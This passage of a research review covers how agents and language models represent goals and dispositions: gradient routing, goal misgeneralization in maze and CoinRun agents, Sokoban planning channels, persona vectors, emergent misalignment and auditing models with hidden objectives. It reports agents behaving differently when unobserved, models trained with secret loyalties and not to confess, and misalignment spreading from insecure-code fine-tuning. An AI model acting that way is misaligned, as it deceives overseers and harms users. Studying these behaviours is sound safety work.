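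In the key task, an input specifies which key the agent should reach. Both direction modules used this input at every strength of the connection penalty, because the target key determines which coordinate each module should follow. Disabling a module therefore removes the ability to move along one axis, whichever key is the target, and no module was dedicated to pursuing a particular key. The penalty separated the agent's skills into modules that shared the goal as an input.

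When Soligo and colleagues reversed the signs of all the weights in a module, the agent moved the wrong way along that module's axis. In the key-seeking agent, the ratio of successes to failures for up and down moves went from 37:1 to 1:103, compared with 9:1 when they disabled the module. This changes where the agent goes by reversing a skill, but it doesn't direct the agent to a target the researchers chose.

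### Choosing where a network learns

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let researchers decide in advance which part of a network learns from which data. Normally each training example can adjust every weight. In gradient routing, each example comes with a mask m that blocks its adjustments outside a chosen region. For a layer with activations a, the next layer receives

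m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no adjustment back to the weights that produced it. The sum is always a, so the whole network still takes part in computing every answer, and the mask changes only what it learns.

To test the method, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and rebuild the images from them. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16, with a penalty that kept the numbers small. A new decoder given only the last 16 numbers could rebuild 5–9 but produced almost the same picture for every digit from 0 to 4. This separation does not happen automatically, since a compression learned from only half the digits also allows good reconstructions of the other half.

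Routing a small amount of data to one part of a network can also concentrate related knowledge there, even when the related data isn't routed. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single entry of the shared list in layers 6–18. After training, that entry was also associated with words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", and increasing it made the model write about California. They call this absorption. They propose that the chosen region learns features that also help with related data, so learning those features elsewhere reduces the training error less.

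Absorption is useful for removing knowledge when the labels are incomplete. In a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons, routed words from stories about trees and forests to them, and deleted the neurons after training. When only some of these stories were labelled, this removed more of the model's ability to predict them than leaving the labelled stories out of training did. It also worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of routed data. When all the forest and tree stories were labelled, leaving them out made the removal harder to reverse by retraining than routing did.

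The separation was less clean in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on biology text, so the model also relied on them heavily for ordinary text. To repair it, they briefly trained the model on ordinary text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge with two biology examples. The error remained 0.18 above its original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

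Their last experiment trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent was supposed to reach the diamond and avoid the ghost, but in many episodes the training process received no label showing which of the two the agent had reached. The agent could see in advance whether a square would be labelled, so it could behave differently when its trainers could not check.

An agent trained with ordinary rewards received −1 for reaching a labelled ghost and +1 for reaching any other square that ended the episode. It learned to avoid ghosts when there were labels and to go to nearby ghosts when there were none. Cloud and colleagues instead built a network with a "diamond expert", a "ghost expert" and a small gating network that set how much each contributed. When an episode ended on a labelled square, they routed learning to the matching expert and trained the gate to select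 it. Unlabelled episodes trained the whole network as usual.

After training, Cloud and colleagues steered the agent by turning off the ghost expert. With labels for 5% of squares, the diamond expert performed about as well as the other methods did with six times as many labels, and it had some success with labels for only 1%. The researchers describe the setting as simplistic and note that the method works only if the network still behaves sensibly after the expert is turned off.

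This agent comes closer to having a goal component than any other network in these experiments. Researchers know where each behaviour is because they put it there, and changing the balance between the experts sends the agent to a different square. But both targets were part of its training, so the experiment doesn't show that editing the network could give it a new target. Each expert also receives the whole map and must compute a route to its own square, so it probably contains its own navigation skill as well as its target. Removing the ghost expert would then remove both. A cleaner design would use one navigation module for both targets and put only the choice of target in a separate part.

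## Where reinforcement-learning agents hold their goals

Cloud and colleagues knew which part of their agent sought diamonds because they had routed the learning there. Ordinary training does not put the goal in a known place, so researchers have to search the finished network for it. One of the most closely studied agents is a simulated mouse in a maze that learned a goal its trainers did not intend.

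### A mouse that learned the wrong goal

A policy network takes in what an agent observes and gives a probability for each action the agent could take. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained one to control a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes. The network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze and chooses whether the mouse moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. The researchers rewarded the mouse for reaching a piece of cheese that was always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

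Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent in unfamiliar surroundings keeps its abilities but pursues something other than its training objective. An agent that gets stuck against walls has lost its abilities instead. To separate the two failures formally, they ask whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by fixed rules. In a small grid world, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading competently for the wrong square was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

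"Reach the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward in every training maze, so the reward could not favour one over the other. More varied training helps agents learn the intended goal. In CoinRun, a video game where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, agents learned to run to the end and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect coins placed anywhere. The mouse needed more variety, and kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position in training had varied over quite a large region.

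### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the mouse, placing the cheese anywhere in the top-right n × n squares for version n. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) mainly studied version 5, a convolutional network with 15 layers and 3.5 million parameters. This mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, so it seemed to have at least two goals. Alex Turner, who helped to propose shard theory, supervised the project.

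The mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path between any two squares. The paths from the start to the cheese and to the corner usually run together and then separate at a "decision square". Mini and colleagues ran the mouse in about 5,000 mazes that had such a square and in which the cheese lay outside the training region. They then fitted a formula that predicted, from features of the maze, whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Three features had a stable effect:

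- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

In each case, the mouse was less likely to go for the cheese when the distance was greater. The formula was right in 82.4% of the mazes not used to fit it, while always predicting "cheese" was right in 71.4%, so the formula made a little over a third fewer errors.

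The straight-line distance to the cheese is the most revealing feature because it should not matter to a mouse that simply wants reward quickly, since only the number of steps affects how soon the reward arrives. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the pursuit of cheese, much as a juice pouch coming into view triggers reaching in Pope and Turner's account. However, this feature's effect was less consistent across networks. In all 13 versions they analysed, the other two features made the mouse less likely to go to the cheese, but the straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

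### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. By inspecting the channels, they found 11 with high activations where the cheese was. When they moved the cheese, the high activations moved with it.

To test whether the network used the information about the cheese's position in the 11 channels, the researchers ran it on one maze while replacing those channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the channels matter only because they give the cheese's position, the replacement should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40%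 when it was in a different place.

The 11% shows that the channels also affect behaviour in other ways, and a stricter measurement suggests that these effects are considerable. Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
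| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the cheese's position mattered less than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels that strongly affect behaviour in general.

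### Retargeting with one activation

If the channels carry the cheese's position to the rest of the network, writing a false position into them should send the mouse there. Mini and colleagues tested this by setting one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point matching a chosen square of the maze. They did not change the weights or the other 32,767 activations in the layer. The mouse often went towards the chosen square and ignored the real cheese.

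The edit did not work everywhere. To measure its success, Mini and colleagues took the cheese out of the maze and scored each possible target square by

P = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of steps on the shortest path to the square and each π is the probability that the mouse takes the correct step. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the 11 channels to +1.0.

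Each score is the geometric mean of the mouse's probabilities of taking each step on a path, so it can be much higher than the probability of completing the path. Suppose a path has four steps, and the mouse takes three of them with certainty but turns the right way at a junction only 20% of the time. Its score is 0.2^(1/4) ≈ 0.67, although it follows the whole path only one time in five. The mouse can therefore average 0.65 or 0.7 and still often fail at the junctions, where its choice matters most. The edit made the mouse more likely to reach the target at every distance from the route to the top-right corner, but squares far from that route remained hard to reach.

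Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they had not found, and describe its goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Part of the gap could also come from the edit, because real cheese produces a natural pattern across the whole network, while the edit produces one isolated peak whose size the researchers tuned by hand.

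They also changed the mouse's behaviour by adding and subtracting whole patterns of activity. A "cheese vector" is the layer's activity in a maze with cheese minus its activity in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector in 100 mazes made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it did not make the mouse more likely to. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version that had an open path to the extreme top-right. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects.

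### Where the cheese is and why the mouse goes there

The cheese-tracking channels only partly pass the four tests for a goal component. Researchers have located 11 of them, but other parts of the network also track cheese, and researchers know of no comparable set for the corner. The edit redirects the mouse to some squares but not others. When the edit works, the mouse still follows the corridors to the marked square, so its skills seem to survive, although Mini and colleagues did not measure them separately.

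Subtracting the cheese vector seems to stop the network from detecting cheese at a particular place, and may leave the mouse still disposed to go to cheese. Removal appears to give the clearest success, because the mouse stops seeking cheese but still finds its way towards the corner. But Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the vector usually has the same effect as taking the cheese out of the picture. A vector from one maze also works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position.

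The channels represent the position of the cheese, not the goal of reaching it. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need channels that track it, and setting one of them to +5.5 would also change the mouse's route, but away from the marked square. The two mice could have identical cheese-tracking channels and opposite goals because their later layers turn the position of the cheese into movement differently. Mini and colleagues did not isolate that part of the network.

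The failure of the added cheese vector fits this reading. If the vector held how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, doubling it should have made the mouse more eager. If it holds the information that cheese is at a certain place, doubling it adds little, because the network already has that information. The attraction could also have been at its maximum already, so this result alone cannot decide between the two explanations.

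The mouse tends to go wherever the channels point, so whatever sets them also sets its target, which is a reason to call them a goal component. They can reasonably be described as a slot for a destination, much like the address field in a navigation system. But the slot can hold only places. Writing to it cannot make the mouse seek gems instead of cheese, or follow the new target when that target moves. The mouse also sometimes ignores the marked square, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so something else in the network weighs the slot against the mouse's tendency to go to the corner. That weighing decides which goal the mouse pursues in a given maze, and it may be spread over many weights.

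Langosco and colleagues trained another agent that would allow a sharper test. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to prefer the colour to the shape. If an edit made this agent choose the red line wherever the two objects were, with both still in view, it would change the agent's preference without moving anything in its map of the maze.

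### The value estimate that the policy never reads

Most agents of this kind have a component that looks like an even better candidate. Langosco and colleagues used actor-critic training, in which the "actor" is the policy and the "critic" learns to estimate how much reward the agent can expect from its current situation. In its simplest form, training calculates

A = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's estimate before an action, V(s′) its estimate afterwards, r the reward received and γ a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. If A is positive, the action turned out better than expected and training makes it more likely. An action with no immediate reward that moves the estimate from 5 to 6 has an A of about 1, so the policy will choose it more often.

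The critic thus contains a score for how desirable each situation is, which resembles a goal. But the policy does not use this score to choose actions. Once training ends, editing or deleting the critic's output therefore does not change the agent's behavior or remove its goal.

The CoinRun agent's behavior diverged from its critic's estimates. Langosco and colleagues compared those estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, so the critic valued being next to the end wall. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent acting on the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall or returned to it, but this one kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. In training there had been nothing beyond the wall, so moving right and seeking the wall had always led to the same place.

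The critic's estimates still shaped the policy during training. The critic would also count as part of the acting agent if the agent used those estimates to choose between moves, as the game-playing system MuZero does when it searches ahead through a learned model before each move. To find out whether a value estimate is a goal component, researchers therefore have to check whether the agent uses it while acting.

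### Plans inside a box-pushing agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable, and a good player has to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game without a built-in model of it. The agent is a recurrent network with three layers of 32 channels each. Each channel is a grid that matches the board, and the network runs three rounds of computation before every move.

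Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activity, to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both far better from the agent's activity than from the board itself. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move.

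To test whether the agent followed these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the direction of the long route to the square where that route starts. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route.

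| Edit in the third layer | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the long route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes the box along the long route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained patterns were less effective for boxes in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%. Even so, this edit was more reliable than retargeting the mouse. The agent still pushed every box onto a target, and the edit changed only how it did so. Bush and colleagues found and changed a plan, which is closer to the agent's choice of action than a goal is.

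Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels represented the plan in a network of the same design, so probes were unnecessary. Of the 96 channels, they classified 59 as path channels, most of them tied to a direction. For example, high activation on a square of a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Another 8 channels mainly recorded the locations of targets, and some recorded boxes or the agent. The rest represented the next move or had no clear role.

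Taufeeque and colleagues disabled the channels' memory by resetting each one at every step, so the network had to recompute it from the current picture. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Resetting a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference did not come from the number of channels. This test is weak evidence about the target channels, because the network can see the targets in the current picture without remembering them.

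The weights show how the network makes its plan. Filters that respond to boxes and targets start short path segments next to them. Other filters extend these segments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. This suppression is a mechanism for choosing between plans. An earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), had found a plan but no such mechanism.

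Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a mesa-optimizer, which by Hubinger and colleagues' definition must have both a search and an explicit objective. The evidence for the search is strong, and the main findings held in four other networks they trained separately. The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Training subtracted 0.1 points for every step, but the strengths of the path activations do not include this penalty. The agent prefers short routes because a short path finishes connecting a box to a target before a long one does. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Even the critic probably gets its estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels, so the estimate depends on the plan rather than determining it.

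If any part of the Sokoban agent holds its goal of putting boxes on targets, the best candidate is the filters that start paths at target squares, though these are also part of its planning skill. Making them respond to a different kind of square could show whether the goal can be changed on its own, if the agent then pushed boxes to the new squares as competently as before. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the skill without changing the goal. They strengthened the path-extending filters by a factor of 1.4, which enabled an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level.

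### Agents that receive their goal as an input

Some agents receive a description of their goal along with their observations. This makes the goal easier to find, because researchers can follow it from the input into the network. But the network may still pursue a slightly different goal from the one it receives.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes an agent that learned an internal representation of each state and was drawn to states whose representations resembled the goal's. When it started close to the goal, it went to the nearest region with a similar representation, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. It often made this detour before reaching the goal. An intervention based on the same similarity made the agent avoid a chosen region and find other routes to the goal. The similarity helps attract the agent,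 which the cheese-tracking channels do not do. But changing a region's representation also changes what the agent takes that region to be, so map and goal are hard to separate in this agent too.

A larger test comes from π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It learned largely from demonstrations rather than rewards, but it acts on a goal as a reinforcement-learning agent does. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that a linear classifier could tell four tasks apart from one of the model's layers with 71.9% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing. Of the layer's 1,024 dimensions, the 20 most informative about the task hardly overlapped with those that controlled movement, which suggests that the goal and the skill occupy separate subspaces.

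The researchers then copied the values of those 20 dimensions from a run on one task into a run on another. The robot's success rate stayed at 100% for three pairs of tasks and was 67% for a fourth, which suggests that the edit left the robot's skills intact. This result would be evidence of a goal component only if the robot had also switched to the task the values came from. If it carried on with its original task, the 20 dimensions may identify the task without controlling which one the robot performs, like the directions that predicted motion and colour in the networks of Saha and colleagues.

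*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports a failed attempt to change the same model's target. The robot received the instruction "Approach the chips" while the researchers strengthened directions in the model's activity that they had linked to words such as "red" and "crimson", or "yellow" and "gold". Over 10 runs per condition, the effect overlapped with that of random directions, and the robot did not consistently move towards the matching colour. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. Ten runs could miss a modest effect, and directions chosen for their link to words may not be the ones that guide the arm.

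### Goals that survive retraining

If an agent kept its goal in a single slot, training it on a new goal could overwrite the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned two, one after the other. Brown and Young then gave each agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair. Some of the objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

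They tested whether one score per object could summarise an agent's choices. With scores a and b, the probability of choosing object A over object B should be

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

so a lead of 1 point means that the agent chooses A about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between these objects.

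The agent's preferences depended on its whole training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the agent trained on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more, and the second goal's new feature less, than it otherwise would have, so reversing the order of training could change the final preferences. Shape usually influenced preferences more than colour did, the opposite of the result for the yellow gem, so which feature an agent learns to value probably depends on the particular objects and networks.

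Brown and Young could predict these preferences with a model that has only a few variables, which they update by simulating the training. They did not look for these variables in the networks, and a few numbers could summarise an agent's behaviour even if its preferences were spread over thousands of weights. Old goals persist, which counts against a slot that holds one target at a time, but a part that stores a value for each feature would also fit the results. Tracking channels like those in the mouse before and after the second stage of training could show whether the agent still detects the old target in the same way. To find where the old target's value is stored, researchers would need an edit that changes the agent's choice while both objects stay in view.

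## Where language models hold objectives and dispositions

A maze agent can only head for places and objects in the maze, so it has few possible goals, and researchers can tell some of them apart by moving the objects. A language model produces text and was never trained to reach one particular thing. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust it using example answers, judgements about which of two answers is better, and automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. Each stage has its own training objective, and the model receives no training scores while it answers a user.

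Prompts make the search harder still, because they change a language model's task without changing its weights. A user can ask for a poem and then for a bug fix, but being able to redirect a model this easily doesn't show that it has a goal component. Researchers have to look for whatever persists from one request to the next, which could be a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter, or an objective that the model pursues whatever the user asked for. Most of the evidence concerns dispositions.

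### Directions for character traits

In 2025, in work from the AI company Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as "evil" or sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the procedure. Researchers write some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it. A second model scores the answers, and researchers keep only those that make sense and clearly show the intended behaviour. They then subtract one average from the other:

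v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h is the activity at one layer, in the transformer's shared list. h̄⁺ is its average over answers that show the trait, and h̄⁻ its average over answers that show the opposite. To steer the model, they add the direction back while it writes:

h ← h + c μ v/|v|

μ is the typical length of h at that layer, so c = 0.1 pushes the activity by a tenth of its usual size.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted these vectors at many points in the training of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3. Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity to the vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. These early vectors still steered the finished model after post-training, even though preference training had weakened the "evil" and sycophantic traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude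 that post-training mostly changes how strongly a model expresses characters it learned earlier.

Since such different directions work, it is also doubtful that any one of them is where the trait is stored. In a second example, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, were 68% and 98% as effective at reducing sycophancy in two models as a vector made for that purpose, although the directions had little in common. Both kinds of vector could act on the same mechanism in later layers, in which case neither needs to contain it.

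Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped a wider range of characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They asked three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, to play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in each. Between 4 and 19 directions in the models' activity accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The direction that accounted for the most variation ran from fantastical characters, such as a ghost or a bard, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' ordinary character, the Assistant, was close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activity minus the average over all the roles.

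Steering the models towards the Assistant made them less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a villain. Steering them away made them more likely to take on another identity. One model that was steered away and prompted to act as an economist wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

A character's position on the axis does not determine its goals. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. The model's position also depended mainly on the user's latest message, and conversations about emotional problems or the model's own nature moved it away from the Assistant. The axis therefore measures how far the model currently is from its usual character, which is closer to a reading of its state than to a store of objectives.

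### Side effects of steering

Lu and colleagues also checked whether the models' skills survived an edit called activation capping. It changes the activity only when it has drifted too far from the Assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

⟨h, v⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ = 5 and v has length 1, a position of 3 moves up to 5, while a position of 7 stays the same. Capping reduced harmful answers to villain prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings based on results from the same kinds of test, so this is a best case. Capping also had to act on several neighbouring layers at once, 8 of 64 in one model and 16 of 80 in another.

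Tests of ability can miss other side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) studied a technique in which developers add a persona vector while fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small, specialised dataset), then remove the vector afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, gradient descent is less likely to build it into the weights. Across all the steering strengths they tried on three models, scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 percentage points.

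The models' refusal of harmful requests changed far more. In one model, the vector for hallucination (inventing facts) cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed above 70%, so the vector affected refusals more than the trait it was named after. Some of this may have reversed damage from the fine-tuning data, which seems to have weakened refusals by itself. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In another model, it raised the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark from 8.2% to 11.9% but lowered unsafe answers on another. Each result comes from a single run, so the small differences may be noise, but the large ones show that a direction extracted for one trait can also affect other traits.

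### Narrow training that changes a model broadly

If dispositions were spread across many unrelated parts, training on one topic should change behaviour mainly on that topic. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to programming. This behaviour, which they called emergent misalignment, occurred in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a longer list. It largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the cause was probably what the examples implied about their author.

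Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each pattern of activity as a combination of a few of them. Their dictionary had 2.1 million directions, called latents. They selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, steered the original model with each, and identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, the "toxic persona" latent, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

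These results meet part of the redirection test, but other latents produced different behaviour, which is evidence against a single switch. The toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a sarcasm latent could produce such errors. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad data misbehaved in different ways, and none matched the effect of any single latent.

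In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar latents in four open models. Steering with one of them made 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Random latents from the same candidate pool had almost no effect. But how strongly a latent caused misalignment did not predict whether subtracting it would realign a misaligned model, and in two of the models the strongest inducers did not do so consistently. The latents whose activity rose most during fine-tuning were also not the ones with the strongest steering effect. A direction can therefore cause a behaviour when researchers steer with it without being the reason that a particular model behaves that way.

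Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tried to separate these possibilities in the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model processed the same answers after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answers were identical, the difference in activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the subspace formed by the four main directions of this difference. The subspaces for different subjects overlapped by about 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Nadaf then removed the shared subspace at different times.

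| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad data, nothing removed | 27.7% |
| Subspace removed from the activity throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% |
| Random subspace removed throughout instead | 27.5% |
| Subspace removed only from the weight updates | 26.6%, against 26.7% without the removal |
| Subspace removed after fine-tuning, while the model answers | About a third fewer |
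| Subspace added to the original model, at the strongest dose that kept answers coherent | 45.4% |

The model apparently needs this subspace to become misaligned in training, but once misaligned it can express most of the behaviour without it. Tests of only the finished model would therefore make the subspace look like a minor part of the mechanism. Nadaf could not tell whether the remaining two thirds of the behaviour used other routes or whether removing the subspace while the model answers is a weaker intervention than removing it during training.

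Removal during training also failed the skills test, because the fine-tuned model no longer gave the bad advice it had been trained on. Its score for doing so fell from 0.902 to 0. This is partly a result of the scoring, which uses the same ratings that define misalignment. But giving reckless advice may also be part of the reckless character, in which case the narrow skill and the broad disposition are not separate. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that they can be separated. Brief training on correct code or correct health advice removed most of the broad misalignment, but the model trained on correct health advice was still more likely to write insecure code.

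It also matters whether an intervention during training pushes a model toward a trait or away from it. Drake and Eberstadt, in a 2026 experiment that Nadaf describes, steered a smaller model away from its persona direction while it trained on bad data, and misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They suggest that gradient descent compensated for the push. The same reasoning explains why preventative steering pushes a model toward the unwanted trait during training.

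### How widely fine-tuning spreads

A compact effect on a model's activity need not come from a compact change in its weights. Nadaf subtracted the part of the weight change that corresponded to the persona subspace, only 0.3% of the total, but this did not selectively reduce misalignment. A model with the subspace edited out of its weights became misaligned again at the same dose of steering as before, and about 97% of the persona directions re-formed inside the part that the edit had cleared. However, all the edits used the same method to translate the subspace into weight changes, and the resulting changes hardly overlapped with those made by fine-tuning, which were concentrated in a small set of directions. The failures therefore do not show that the disposition is spread throughout the weights.

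Preventing fine-tuning from writing into that small set was more effective, but it also weakened a skill that could be useful for writing fiction. The model's score for preferring misaligned answers fell by 0.541, compared with 0.149 for the same restriction on random directions. On another test, its score for portraying a competent villain when asked fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while the random restriction left it almost unchanged.

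In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for emergent misalignment. Attention heads are the units of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They copied each head into the original model and ranked the heads by how far each one moved that model's activity towards the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. They then replaced the top five heads' contributions in each copy with those of the original model.

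| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Five of the model's 576 heads, under 1%, accounted for much of the effect, and the answers stayed coherent. But the medical copy kept more than half of its misalignment, and the final test used only nine questions. Replacing a head with its original version also disrupts the model less than deleting it. Deletion would show whether the heads also serve ordinary skills.

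Other measurements suggest that the effects of training concentrate in some layers but extend across topics. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) describes copying activity from a preference-trained model into its base model, one layer at a time. The middle layers accounted for most of the change in behaviour, and the early and late layers for little. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared how narrow fine-tuning changed a model's activity on its training prompts and on unrelated prompts. The two sets of changes overlapped moderately to strongly, so the effects were not confined to the subject of the training data.

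### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers already knew what behaviour they were looking for, but in an auditing game the investigator does not. One team trains a model to have a secret behaviour or objective, and the investigator tries to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025 on a model they had trained to have a hidden objective. One of their techniques, user persona sampling, makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may contain information the model has learned to withhold when it answers as the Assistant.

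In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger version. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. They then trained all the models not to confess. Another language model acted as the investigator and could chat with the target and use one extra tool. It had ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

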